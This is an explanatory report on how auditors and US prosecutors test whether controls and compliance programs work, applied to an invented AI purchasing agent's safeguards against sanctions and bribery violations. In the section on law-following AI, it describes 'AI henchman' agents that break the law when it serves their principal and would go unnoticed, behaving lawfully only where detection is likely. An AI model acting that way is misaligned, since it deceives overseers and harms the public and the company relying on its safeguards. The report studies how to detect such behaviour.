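# Design effectiveness and operating effectiveness: testing whether compliance programs and AI agents' legal safeguards work in practice

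## Controls, compliance programs and the legal safeguards of AI agents

In auditing, a control is a step or mechanism meant to prevent or detect a particular kind of error or violation. For example, a shop might guard against theft and miscounting by counting its till every evening and comparing the cash with the sales record. Auditors assess whether a control would work if staff carried it out as prescribed, which is its design effectiveness, and whether staff consistently carry it out that way, which is its operating effectiveness. A well-designed control can still fail in operation, for instance if the manager signs the count sheet on a busy Friday without opening the drawer.

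Prosecutors ask a similar question about a company's compliance program, which is the set of policies, training, checks and reporting lines the company uses to try to keep its people within the law. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools, with limited supervision. A company that lets an agent pay its suppliers will put safeguards in place to keep the agent from breaking the law. Anyone outside the company who wants to rely on those safeguards is in the same position as an auditor looking at the signed count sheet.

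### Controls, objectives and deviations

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, also writes the rules that federal managers follow when they set up controls. In the 2025 edition of GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*, controls consist of policies, which state what management expects, and procedures, which are the actions that put those policies into effect. GAO groups the purposes of controls into effective operations, reliable reporting, and compliance with laws and regulations. Most auditing standards for companies deal with reporting, but their terms apply to compliance with little change.

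Every control needs a control objective, which states what the control should achieve. *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing internal control at US public companies, describes a control objective as "a specific target against which to evaluate the effectiveness of controls". "No payment reaches a sanctioned party" is specific enough, because a single payment to such a party would miss the target. "We take sanctions seriously" is too vague to test, because nothing that happens in the payments office could count as missing it.

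Preventive controls act before an error or violation occurs. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* gives the example of a rule that the employee who can initiate a payment to a vendor may not also sign the vendor's check. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice. Detective controls find the problem afterwards, for example by comparing the company's cash records with the bank's and investigating every difference. The value of a detective control depends on what the company can still do once it finds the problem. A bookkeeper can correct a wrong entry a week later, but if money has already gone to a sanctioned party, the company has broken the law, even though it can still report the violation and try to prevent another.

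A deviation is one instance in which a person or a system fails to carry out a control as prescribed, whether or not a violation follows. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, gives the example of a payment that shows no evidence of the required approval but may still be properly authorized and recorded. The manager may, for instance, have agreed to it by telephone and forgotten to sign. Auditors therefore ordinarily expect deviations at a given rate to produce errors in the accounts at a lower rate.

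A violation can also occur when people carry out a control correctly. A clerk can check a new supplier's name against the sanctions list exactly as the procedure requires, find nothing because the supplier has registered under another name, and pay a sanctioned party. The number of detected violations is therefore a poor guide to whether people are carrying out a control. The PCAOB draws this conclusion for financial reporting, where an auditor must test a control directly and may not infer its effectiveness from the absence of detected errors in the accounts.

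GAO asks for reasonable rather than absolute assurance, since people make mistakes, managers override rules and employees collude. An auditor may judge a control effective despite some deviations.

### Who tests controls, and why

Congress made internal accounting controls a legal duty in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which also forbids companies to bribe foreign officials. According to the Center for Audit Quality, public companies must maintain controls that give reasonable assurance that, among other things, their transactions follow management's authorization. Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added a requirement that management assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year and publish the result. Section 404(b) requires most large public companies to have their independent auditor report on those controls as well. Congress later exempted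 smaller companies and some newly public ones from the auditor requirement because of the cost.

A company can fail this audit even if its accounts are accurate. It fails if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls would miss a serious misstatement, and the PCAOB says explicitly that this does not depend on whether a misstatement has actually occurred. This year's figures may be right by luck, and investors also want to know about next year's.

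An external audit of a company's controls may add something to management's own testing. The Center for Audit Quality cites a 2009 study of companies that had declared their controls effective. Those without an external audit of the controls had a restatement rate 46 percent higher than those with one. (A restatement is a correction of published accounts.) This comparison is suggestive at best, because the companies without an audit tend to be smaller and may restate more often for reasons unrelated to auditing. The Center is also affiliated with the accountants' professional body. Still, one would expect more restatements when the people who run the controls are the only ones testing them.

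When the US Justice Department decides how to treat a company under investigation, its prosecutors ask whether the compliance program works in practice, because almost any large company can produce written policies. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, published a framework for sanctions compliance programs in May 2019. *New OFAC Guidance On Compliance Programs* (2019), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, lists the framework's five components: management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, staff training, and testing and auditing of the program. No regulation requires companies to follow the framework, and it prescribes no specific controls. *OFAC formalizes expectations for sanctions compliance programs*, by the law firm Buckley, explains that the controls should identify prohibited transactions, escalate them to someone who can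 decide, and prevent them. Software that screens customers and counterparties is one way to do this.

### AI agents and law-following AI

Definitions of an AI agent vary in how much capability they require. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues define an agent as a system that can do anything a person can do in front of a computer, as competently as a human expert. They chose this definition to motivate their argument and thought that lawmakers would probably want a less demanding one. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which records a meeting of some forty scholars in Cambridge, describes agents more broadly as systems that pursue relatively complex goals in complex environments, plan independently, and take actions directly. A program that pays invoices on its own can meet this description without being an expert at anything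 else.

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "law-following AI" for agents that developers design to refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. An order to pay a sanctioned supplier, for example, is illegal. Illegal means are harder to anticipate. A manager might lawfully tell an agent to get a shipment through customs by Friday, and the agent might find that the quickest way is to pay the customs officer. The term also refers to a policy proposal that the law require such design in certain settings, and to the field of research around it.

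Older legal scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think that approach is out of date because current models can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them with some reliability. They propose that developers design agents to follow the law in general. They care most about central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and do not ask for perfect obedience to every law. They leave open whether an agent may sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal. They think the case for law-following agents is strongest where agents exercise government power. Many offences require intent, and it is unclear whether a machine can have it, so they adopt the working assumption that an agent violates the law if a human who took similar actions would likely be violating it.

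This generality both helps and hinders someone who has to test an agent. "Follows the law", like "takes sanctions seriously", is too broad a control objective to test directly. A tester has to break it down into specific targets, which won't cover everything the designers hoped for.

O'Keefe and colleagues call the opposite of a law-following agent an "AI henchman". A henchman is loyal to its principal, the person or company it works for, and breaks the law when doing so serves the principal's interests on balance. It will often obey the law, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid getting caught. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that loyal agents will not follow the law by default.

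A henchman and a law-following agent will therefore look much alike wherever detection is likely and the penalty is heavy. They differ when a violation would be advantageous and would probably go unnoticed, and an outside examiner is unlikely to find many such cases by looking at everyday work.

### The purchasing agent

From here on, the example is an invented company whose AI purchasing agent makes 40,000 payments a quarter. The agent reads invoices, matches them against orders and deliveries, and pays suppliers through the company's payment software.

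The company may not pay a sanctioned party, a person or organization with which the government forbids dealings, so the software screens every payee. Of the 40,000 payments, 600 go to intermediaries who deal with governments for the company, such as customs brokers and licensing consultants. An intermediary can hand part of its fee to an official as a bribe, so a company lawyer must approve each of the 600 before payment. The developer has trained the agent to refuse unlawful payments, the company instructs it to do the same, and the agent logs its actions.

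A legal safeguard is anything meant to keep an agent's actions lawful. The purchasing agent has six layers of them.

| Layer | What it consists of | In the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Tendencies that the developer instils in the model during training | The agent tends to refuse payments that it recognizes as unlawful |
| Written instructions | Text that the company supplies to the agent for its work | Refuse unlawful payments; hold intermediaries' invoices for the lawyer |
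| Permission limits | Restrictions on the tools and data open to the agent | The agent can make payments but cannot alter the sanctions list or enter the lawyer's approval |
| Automatic checks | Ordinary software that compares each action with a fixed rule | The screen compares every payee with the sanctions list |
| Human approval | A person's consent before the action goes ahead | The lawyer approves each of the 600 payments |
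| Monitoring | Records of the agent's actions, and review of those records | The agent logs what it does |

Several of these layers resemble familiar internal controls. The lawyer's approval is a version of the rule that separates initiating a payment from signing the check, and permission limits restrict the agent as passwords and access codes restrict a clerk. Monitoring is the detective layer, but it detects problems only if someone reads the log or compares it with a second record, such as the bank's. The other layers are preventive.

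Trained behaviour is less predictable than the other layers, which is a good reason to have them. The screen performs one narrow check the same way every time, unless someone changes the list or the settings. Training might lead the agent to balk at a "consultancy fee" that looks like a bribe, which no list of names would catch, but nobody can tell from inspecting the model when it will do so. According to Lawfare, developers do not yet know how to build systems that reliably do what their principals intend, let alone what the law requires.

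Having several layers also makes each one harder to judge. If the agent declines to pay a sanctioned supplier, the payment never reaches the screen. If the screen would have stopped the payment anyway, the agent's refusal did not change the outcome. And if no money reached a sanctioned party during a quarter, that may only be because no sanctioned party sent an invoice.

Suppose a regulator, or a bank that handles the payments, asks the company whether its safeguards work. The company provides its written policy, which covers sanctions and intermediaries clearly and in full, and the agent's configuration, which has the screen switched on and the approval rule in place. It also provides a good score from a test of how often the agent refused unlawful payment requests. All of this may be genuine, but none of it is a record of the 40,000 payments, so it doesn't show whether the safeguards worked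 on them. A summary figure for the quarter could also mislead, because the 600 payments that needed the lawyer's approval are only 1.5 percent of the total. Even if the lawyer had approved none of them in time, the company could truthfully report that 98.5 percent of its payments had met every requirement.

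## How auditors tell a control's design from its operation

US auditors take the distinction from AS 2201, the PCAOB standard they use to judge whether a control would stop errors or fraud large enough to distort the accounts. The standard's time frame and measure of seriousness apply less well than the rest of its reasoning to a rule against bribes or payments that violate sanctions.

### The design test

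To test a control's design, the auditor asks whether it would meet its objective if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as the company prescribes. A control can pass this test even if nobody has ever operated it, as when the whole payments office ignores a rule that would work if they followed it.

To apply the test, the auditor has to know how a payment moves through the company and where it could go wrong. Auditors usually learn this from a walkthrough, in which they follow a single transaction from start to finish using the same documents and systems as the staff. At the company with the purchasing agent, an auditor might pick a customs broker's invoice for $4,200 and trace it from the agent's inbox through the match with an order, the sanctions screen and the lawyer's approval to the bank transfer and the ledger.

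One ordinary invoice will usually go through without trouble, so the PCAOB wants auditors to ask about more than that one invoice. For example, they might ask what happens if the broker sends three invoices on the same day, who approves invoices when the lawyer is on holiday, and how the agent knows that a new supplier is an intermediary. If a consultant who deals with a ministry is listed in the supplier file under "marketing services", the consultant's invoice never reaches the lawyer, however careful she is. A walkthrough that combines such questions with observation and a review of documents is ordinarily enough to judge design.

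The result also depends on how the company words the control objective. If the objective is "a lawyer approves every payment to an intermediary", the lawyer's approval meets it almost by definition. If it is "no payment to an intermediary funds a bribe", the auditor has to judge whether a competent lawyer could recognize a bribe from the material provided. A lawyer who sees only a name and an amount probably couldn't. She would need at least the contract, a description of the work and some evidence that the intermediary did it.

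Under AS 2201, auditors test the controls that, alone or together, address a given risk, and can skip redundant ones unless redundancy is itself an objective. If a small company has too few people to separate duties in the usual way, the auditor evaluates what it does instead.

### The operating test and implementation

In the operating test, the auditor no longer supposes that the control is performed as designed. He checks whether it is, and whether the person who performs it has the authority and competence to do so effectively. Suppose the lawyer goes on leave for three weeks and her assistant enters the approvals under her name. Every approval still comes in before the payment, so the record looks the same as in any other month, but the control has not operated.

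AS 2201 goes directly from design to operation. The international standard ISA 315, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board revised in 2019, has auditors first check whether the company has implemented the control, meaning that the control exists and the company is using it. Auditors evaluate the design before implementation, because there is little point in checking whether a company uses a control that could not work. To confirm implementation, they need more than the staff's word, so they might watch someone perform the control or inspect a document that it produced.

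Implementation is a fact about one moment. On June 30 the auditor may find the approval rule in the agent's instructions, an approval screen in the payment software, and an invoice that the lawyer approved that morning. He now knows that the control exists outside the policy manual. He does not know what happened in April and May. (The gap is narrower for software that applies one fixed rule every time.)

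In practice, the boundary between implementation and operation is blurry. Walkthroughs usually include some re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again, and the PCAOB accepts that a walkthrough can give enough evidence of operation if the risk is low. But a walkthrough of one invoice would not give enough evidence that a lawyer reviewing invoices can reliably recognize bribes.

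### Type 1 and Type 2 reports

Companies often outsource part of their work to a provider, such as a payroll service or a payment processor. If every customer's auditor visited the provider to test the same controls, the provider would have little time for other work. The provider therefore hires one auditor and shares the resulting report with its customers. The international standard for these reports, ISAE 3402, and its American counterpart define two types of report.

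In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the provider has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably, as of a specified date. The description must present the system as actually implemented, so a Type 1 report covers both design and implementation. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results.

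Suppose an outside provider runs the purchasing agent's sanctions screen. The company learns from a Type 1 report dated June 30 that the screen was in place on that date and would catch listed names if it ran as described. A Type 2 report for January to June might add that the auditor checked whether the provider loaded each new sanctions list on time during those months. A company that must account for its May payments needs the Type 2 report. A new provider may have only a Type 1 report because there is no period to test yet.

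A Type 2 report also has limits. It may cover a period ending in June when the customer needs assurance through September. The provider's controls usually depend on customers doing certain things themselves, such as supplying each payee's full legal name. The auditor may give a favorable overall opinion and still list deviations in the test results, so a careful customer reads both.

### Four combinations in the lawyer's approval

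A control can pass one test and fail the other. Two versions of the company's approval rule illustrate this. The strict version, which the company adopted, requires the lawyer to see every payment to an intermediary before the money leaves. A looser version would send her only invoices above $10,000.

The looser rule sends the lawyer only invoices above $10,000, so an intermediary can avoid review by splitting a $27,000 fee into three invoices of $9,000. The control can operate exactly as designed, with the lawyer reading every larger invoice carefully and on time, and still fail to stop the bribe.

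| | The lawyer reads each file and approves before payment | The lawyer signs a batch at the end of the month, after payment |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict rule** | Design and operation both pass, though a convincing false invoice may still deceive her | Design passes and operation fails: she can report a bad payment but cannot stop it |
| **$10,000 threshold** | Design fails and operation passes: she never sees the split fee | Design and operation both fail |

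The two faults require different searches. An auditor who samples the lawyer's approvals will never find the split fee, because its invoices are not among those approvals. He has to start from the list of all payments and add up what each intermediary received. He can find late signing by comparing the date of each approval with the date the bank sent the money.

The two faults also need different remedies. Reminding the lawyer to be prompt doesn't change the threshold. If the company has both faults and removes only the threshold, it will send more invoices to a lawyer who still signs them too late.

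Some failures are hard to classify. If the payment software lets the agent pay before the lawyer has approved, late approval is an operating failure under the wording of AS 2201, because the strict rule would have worked if people had followed it. One could also call it a design fault, since a better system would block the payment. And when people keep failing to follow a rule, the rule may be too demanding. An auditor who classifies this as an operating failure and recommends a reminder has probably missed the cause, since six hundred invoices a quarter is nine or ten every working day, and a lawyer with other duties may not keep up.

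### What each kind of evidence is worth

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test, from weakest to strongest, by the evidence they ordinarily produce: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance.

Inquiry means asking the lawyer whether she approves every invoice before payment. She may sincerely say yes, but inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. Auditors sometimes stop there anyway. The PCAOB also inspects audit firms' work, and its *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) describes an audit in which a manager compared spending with the budget using system reports. KPMG tested a control over changes to such reports, but its only check on whether that control covered the reports the manager used was to ask.

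For observation, the auditor might sit beside the lawyer for an afternoon, but this shows him only how she works while being watched. Inspection lets him check past months by comparing the dates of approvals and payments, as far as the records include them.

In re-performance, the auditor takes the file as the lawyer had it, reaches his own decision, and compares it with hers. This is the strongest test because he no longer depends on her account of what she did. But it can miss a lawyer who approves everything unread if nearly all the invoices should be approved, because she and the auditor will agree on every harmless one. If only a handful of the 600 invoices deserve a refusal, a small random sample will probably contain none, so the auditor should also pick out some doubtful ones.

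An auditor needs more evidence when the risk is higher. Under AS 2201, the risk is higher if, for example, the control involves complex judgment, relies on an individual, or has recently been taken over by someone new. The lawyer's approval depends on one person's judgment about a serious crime, so the auditor needs more evidence for it than for the evening count of a shop's till.

Auditors may use tests done by a company's own internal auditors, but they should not use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent. The riskier the control, the more of the testing auditors have to do themselves.

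### When the auditor tests

An opinion under AS 2201 applies to a single date, usually the last day of the company's financial year. Tests over a longer period give more evidence, and so do tests closer to that date, so auditors have to balance the two. If they test in September, they must then decide what more evidence they need for the remaining months, a process called rolling the results forward. That depends on the risk, the September results, the time left and any changes since. If the risk is low, asking the staff may be enough, as a limited exception to the rule about inquiry.

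Testing a control too late can be as bad as testing it too early. Another of KPMG's clients held customers' assets that it could access only with passwords stored on mobile devices. KPMG tested the client's control over initiating and approving transactions with these devices, but the transactions it tested took place after year end. According to the PCAOB, KPMG did nothing to establish that the control had been the same at year end, or that the client had been able to use the devices then.

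A company may replace a faulty control before the date of the opinion. If the new control has run long enough to test, auditors can ignore the old one in their opinion on internal control. But they still have to test the old control if they rely on it to audit the accounts.

This rule makes sense for investors who want to know the state of the controls now, but less sense for legal compliance. If the lawyer signed late until September and promptly from October, the company may deserve a clean opinion on December 31, but a bribe it paid in March is still illegal. Anyone asking whether the safeguards worked on a given quarter's payments has to test the controls in force that quarter.

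The PCAOB also tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year and make them unpredictable. Auditors might change the months they look at, the number of tests, or the mix of methods. If the payments office knows that the auditor always asks for invoices from November, it can take special care with those invoices.

### Deviations and how serious they are

An auditor can conclude that a control is failing from the invoices he examined. He generally needs more evidence to conclude that it works, because that conclusion also has to cover all the invoices he did not examine.

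Suppose the auditor picks ten of the lawyer's approvals at random and finds that three came after payment. If she were late only one time in twenty, three or more late approvals would turn up in about one sample in ninety, so he can be fairly confident that she is late more often than that. He could conclude much less from ten on-time approvals, because a lawyer who was late one time in five would still produce ten in a row about one time in nine.

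A single deviation does not by itself show whether a control works. Under AS 2201, the auditor must determine how it affects the risk and the evidence still needed. A late approval on a day when the system was down is probably harmless, but a late approval for a consultant whom the sales director personally recommended is more worrying because it may mean that some people can get around the rule.

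Auditors judge how serious a weakness is by how likely the controls are to miss something and how large the damage could be. Suppose someone switched off the sanctions screen for two weeks, and the agent made about 6,000 payments while it was off. A later check finds that none of the payees was on the sanctions list. The weakness is just as serious as if one had been, because the screen would not have stopped a payment to a listed payee while it was off.

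Another control can compensate for the weakness only if it is precise enough to catch the same problem. A bank's screening of the same payments against the same list may be precise enough, but a monthly review of total spending is not. Several small weaknesses that affect the same risk can also add up to a serious weakness.

Under AS 2201, auditors measure damage by its effect on the accounts, and they are not required to look for weaknesses too small to matter there. A $3,000 bribe would be too small to matter in a large company's accounts, but it would still be a crime. The PCAOB makes some allowance for this by treating senior management fraud of any amount as a sign of a serious weakness. Even so, a clean opinion on financial reporting is weak evidence that a company would catch small bribes.

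### Hard cases

Some controls operate only after an event that may never occur. If the sanctions screen finds a match, the agent must hold the payment and the lawyer must decide what to do with it. In a quarter without a match, the screen runs 40,000 times but the procedure for handling matches never runs, so the screen's good record is no evidence about the procedure. The auditor can still judge the procedure's design and confirm that the company has put it in place. He can also test it by entering a fictitious supplier under a listed name and checking whether the agent holds the payment and the lawyer responds.

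That test shows the procedure could work on the day he tried it, which is closer to evidence of implementation than of operation over a period. In such cases, service auditors, who write the Type 1 and Type 2 reports, commonly state that nothing triggered the control, so they could not test it. Reporting "no deviations" would also be true, but it would mislead the reader.

Other controls leave no record. The payments manager may read the day's list every evening and ask about anything odd. On most evenings he finds nothing odd, so there is no record that he looked. The PCAOB accepts that some controls produce no documents, and gives management's philosophy and operating style as an example. For less formal companies, it suggests combining inquiry with observation, informal records or re-performance. An auditor could ask the staff what questions the manager has raised, search for e-mails about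 them, and read some old lists to check for anything the manager should have queried. None of this would show that the manager read the list on a particular evening. If the company needs to show that, it can have him sign each list.

A signature doesn't prove that a review took place. Suppose a lawyer who must review invoices before payment approves the week's 46 in four minutes, too quickly to have reviewed them. All 46 approvals are deviations, because the control is the review and the signature only records it. An auditor who inspects the records will still find nothing wrong, since every approval is in her name and dated before the payment. To discover the problem, the auditor has to ask the lawyer what she looks at, what would make her refuse an invoice, and whether she has ever refused one. The auditor can also check how long each approval took and re-perform the review on the doubtful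 invoices.

Auditors often test a review without evaluating what the reviewers actually did. The PCAOB found this problem in three of the eight KPMG audits it considered seriously deficient, and the PCAOB (2026) made the same criticism of two audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). One was of an energy company that had to estimate how much oil and gas its properties would produce. PwC tested the company's review of those estimates but did not evaluate how the reviewers judged whether the underlying assumptions were reasonable. The PCAOB (2026) report on BDO, a smaller firm, describes another such case, which involved assumptions about the value of goodwill.

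### How often auditors fall short

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year. Part I.A of each inspection report lists the audits in which the firm issued its opinion without enough evidence to support it. A listing does not mean that the client's accounts were wrong or its controls ineffective. The inspectors see the auditor's files and the client's public disclosures but have no direct access to the client's books.

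The table shows the number of Part I.A audits in which the firm did not sufficiently test the design or operation of the controls it had selected. It combines the figures for KPMG, PwC and BDO with those from the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Ernst & Young | 8 | 13 | 2 |
| PwC | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| BDO | 9 | 6 | 2 |
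| Total | 29 | 31 | 10 |
| Share of inspected audits that covered internal control | 17% | 16% | 5% |

The PCAOB (2026) listed only three Deloitte audits in 2025. In two of them, the auditors erred at an earlier stage by not identifying and testing any control over a relevant risk.

In one of the BDO cases, a health care company planned to sell some of its businesses and had to estimate what they were worth. Its reviewers had to check, among other things, that the estimates followed accounting rules. BDO tested these reviews but did not notice that the reviewers had not carried out that check as designed. The company had estimated a value below zero for some of the assets. According to the PCAOB, after the inspection the company corrected its published accounts and BDO changed its opinion on the company's controls to adverse.

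A financial company had a plan for checking the risk ratings of its commercial loans, and its audit committee had approved the plan. The PCAOB found that KPMG had tested the operation of this control without taking into account that the company's reviewers had not finished the checks.

Inspection results have improved quickly. At the four largest firms, the share of inspected audits listed in Part I.A fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025 (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). BDO and Grant Thornton, the other two firms whose reports came out at the same time, were at 34 and 33 percent. The average across all six firms was 13 percent, half the previous year's rate, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2026). Smaller firms seem to do worse. Among all the firms that the PCAOB inspected,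 the rate was 39 percent in 2024 (Ohio Society of CPAs, 2025, *PCAOB report notes significant audit improvement across largest accounting firms*).

Ernst & Young told Ho and Flook that its result came from a $1 billion investment in technology and people. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the regulator may instead have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The PCAOB dated all four large firms' reports the same day last year, but spread this year's over nine weeks. The post takes this as a hint that some firms may have persuaded the board to drop findings, but admits that this is speculation because the process is confidential.

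He also calculates that chance would produce an improvement as large as the Big Four's only once in 14,000 times. That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether auditing improved, inspections became more lenient, or the PCAOB chose different audits to inspect. The PCAOB picks most audits for inspection because they look risky, and it warns that results are not necessarily comparable from year to year because the mix of audits changes.

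Readers cannot separate them using the published reports either. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the audit committees of the firms' clients could ask their auditors which findings were in the draft report but not the final one, and why.

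## The Justice Department's question whether a program works in practice

An auditor usually tests controls without knowing of any violation, whereas a prosecutor looks at a company's controls because someone there has probably committed a crime. Under US federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company forbade it. A good compliance program is therefore not a defense in court, but it can persuade prosecutors to bring no charges or to accept a smaller penalty.

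Section 9-28.800 of the Justice Manual, the U.S. Department of Justice's rulebook for its own lawyers, sets out three questions about compliance programs. The Department's Criminal Division explains how to answer them in *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024). Prosecutors use the answers to decide what form a case should take, how large a fine to seek, and whether to require an independent monitor.

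### The three questions

Prosecutors ask whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith, and whether it works in practice.

To judge the design, prosecutors start with how the company makes its money and where its people are most likely to break the law. They then look at its policies, training, reporting lines and dealings with third parties. They ask, for example, whether the contract says what a third party will do, whether the third party did it, and whether the fee is in line with what others charge for such work in that industry and region. These questions would also apply to the purchasing agent's 600 payments to intermediaries.

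The Criminal Division restates the question about good faith as whether the program has enough resources and power to function. Prosecutors might ask whether the compliance staff can go directly to the board, whether they have ever stopped a deal, and whether managers have turned down their requests for money. Prosecutors also compare the technology the company uses to find business with the technology it uses to find wrongdoing. They would ask why the company bought faster payment software, for example, if it had refused the lawyer an assistant.

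Under this heading, the Department tells prosecutors to look for a "paper program", which the Justice Manual contrasts with one that the company implements, resources, reviews and revises effectively. A program with an excellent policy manual and sincere designers is still a paper program if the company doesn't give it the people, money or authority it needs.

To find out whether the program works in practice, prosecutors look at how the company tests and improves it, investigates suspicions, and responds to misconduct.

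The Department says that these topics are neither a checklist nor a formula. That makes sense because a small importer and a global bank need different programs. It also means that two prosecutors could judge the same program differently, and that a company can't calculate in advance how its program will be judged.

### How the guidance changed from 2017 to 2026

The Criminal Division's Fraud Section published the first version of the guidance in February 2017 as a list of questions under eleven topics. According to NAVEX, which sells compliance software, the Division first organized it around the three questions in April 2019.

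In 2019, the Division explained good faith as whether the company was implementing the program effectively. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2020) instead explains it in terms of the program's resources and power. The change mattered because it is hard to implement a program effectively if it doesn't work in practice, so the 2019 question nearly repeated the question whether the program works. Prosecutors can assess resources separately, using budgets and organization charts.

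The 2020 text also shows that the Criminal Division added the words "in practice" itself, since the quotation from the Justice Manual ends with the question whether the program works. Without the added words, the question could be read as whether the program would work if used, in the sense that an unused fire extinguisher works. The addition makes that reading harder.

The Division kept the question unchanged in the 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* and in the fifth version, released on September 23, 2024. *Key Insights from DOJ's September 2024 Update* (Jestin, Bitkower et al., 2024) links the 2024 changes to the Department's new incentives for whistleblowers and its concern about technologies such as AI.

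The Department has since changed much of its policy on corporate crime, but it doesn't seem to have replaced the 2024 guidance. In May 2025, the Criminal Division revised its enforcement policy to encourage companies to report their own misconduct, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Corporate Fraud Enforcement*. On March 10, 2026, the Department adopted a similar policy for all criminal matters. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) says the new policy supersedes the corporate enforcement policies of individual divisions and US Attorney's offices. These policies mainly cover what a company gains by reporting its misconduct, while the *Evaluation* covers how to judge its compliance program. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First Ever Department Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* says the standards for remediation did not change, so companies must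 still have an effective program based on their risks.

Under the new policy, Debevoise notes, the Department will not impose a monitor on a company that reports its own misconduct and cooperates fully. A monitor spends years inside a company checking whether its compliance program works in practice. Without one, outsiders will have less evidence of whether the promised improvements lasted.

On October 1, 2026, the Department's National Fraud Enforcement Division told its prosecutors to give "great weight" to factors such as management's involvement, concealment and how long the misconduct lasted. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive*, prosecutors must still follow the principles in the Justice Manual. Those principles include the three questions.

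The Department then issued guidance specifically about AI on December 3, 2026. The guidance uses the term "Super Intelligence", which MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* explains is the Trump administration's name for AI. Prosecutors will use the guidance to evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, according to the Department's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026). Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force, urged companies to set the scope of an agent's authority, monitor its effects in real time and welcome independent testing.

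Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that prosecutors should consider whether a company's records reliably show what people told the AI to do, what warnings there were, and what the system did. The guidance creates no new legal obligations and does not require any particular way of keeping records. But prosecutors may ask a company to justify "zero data retention", which means that an AI model's provider does not store what users send to the model or what it produces. If the purchasing agent paid a bribe under such an arrangement, and the company kept no copy of its own, it might be impossible to tell whether an employee had instructed the agent to skip the lawyer.

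### What prosecutors ask, and about which dates

Prosecutors judge the program both as it was when the offense took place and as it is when they decide whether to bring charges. Suppose a sales manager at the company with the purchasing agent arranges a bribe through a customs broker in March. The company discovers it in October, and prosecutors decide the following June. They need to know how well the program worked in March and how well it works in June.

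The U.S. Department of Justice acknowledges that one of the hardest things to assess is whether a compliance program was working when the misconduct occurred, especially if the company did not detect it immediately. Prosecutors have to infer this from what people did at the time. They ask how the misconduct came to light, what resources the company had for investigating suspicions, and whether its program had a record of preventing or detecting other misconduct.

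For the later date, prosecutors ask whether the program has kept up with the company's risks and whether the company has honestly worked out why the misconduct happened. A program that was poor in March may be good by June, and a good program can get worse, for example if half the compliance staff leave during the investigation.

The two dates also matter for different decisions. Under the federal Sentencing Guidelines, the fine depends partly on whether the company had an effective program when the misconduct occurred. To decide whether the company needs a monitor, prosecutors look at the program as of the settlement date and ask whether the company has tested its improvements to show that they would prevent or detect similar misconduct. The new program doesn't change whether the company had an effective one in March, but it may spare the company a monitor.

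Prosecutors ask which kinds of audit would have found the problem, whether the company carried them out, what the auditors found, and what management did about it. If the internal auditors reported in January that the lawyer was approving invoices after payment, and nobody replied, the company's testing found the problem but management failed to act on it.

Since 2024, they have also asked whether a company that uses AI monitors and tests it to check that it works as intended, and how quickly the company can detect and correct the AI's bad decisions. As part of the design question, they ask what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess its AI. The company could answer by giving the same doubtful invoices to the agent and several experienced purchasing clerks. If the agent missed four in ten and the clerks missed five in ten, the company would learn that the agent did slightly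 better on those invoices, but that both missed a worrying share.

Prosecutors ask whether qualified, independent people carried out internal investigations and how high in the company the findings were reported. They also ask about personal phones and messaging apps. Even a very good investigator may find little if the sales manager and the broker arranged everything in disappearing messages.

Finally, prosecutors ask what the company did to remedy the misconduct. They want to know which controls failed, where the money for the misconduct came from, whether there were earlier warnings, and whether the managers responsible faced any consequences. They expect a root-cause analysis that examines why the misconduct was possible as well as who committed it.

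### How well the questions fit design and operation

The Department's questions resemble the auditor's two tests but do not match them exactly.

| What prosecutors ask | Closest test in auditing | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Is the program well designed? | Design effectiveness | Prosecutors judge the whole program, and include matters of operation such as whether employees understood their training |
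| Does it have enough resources and power? | Part of operating effectiveness | Auditors ask whether the person performing a control has the authority and competence to do it; prosecutors also look at budgets, pay and access to the board |
| Does it work in practice? | Operating effectiveness | Prosecutors also ask whether misconduct came to light and how the company responded |

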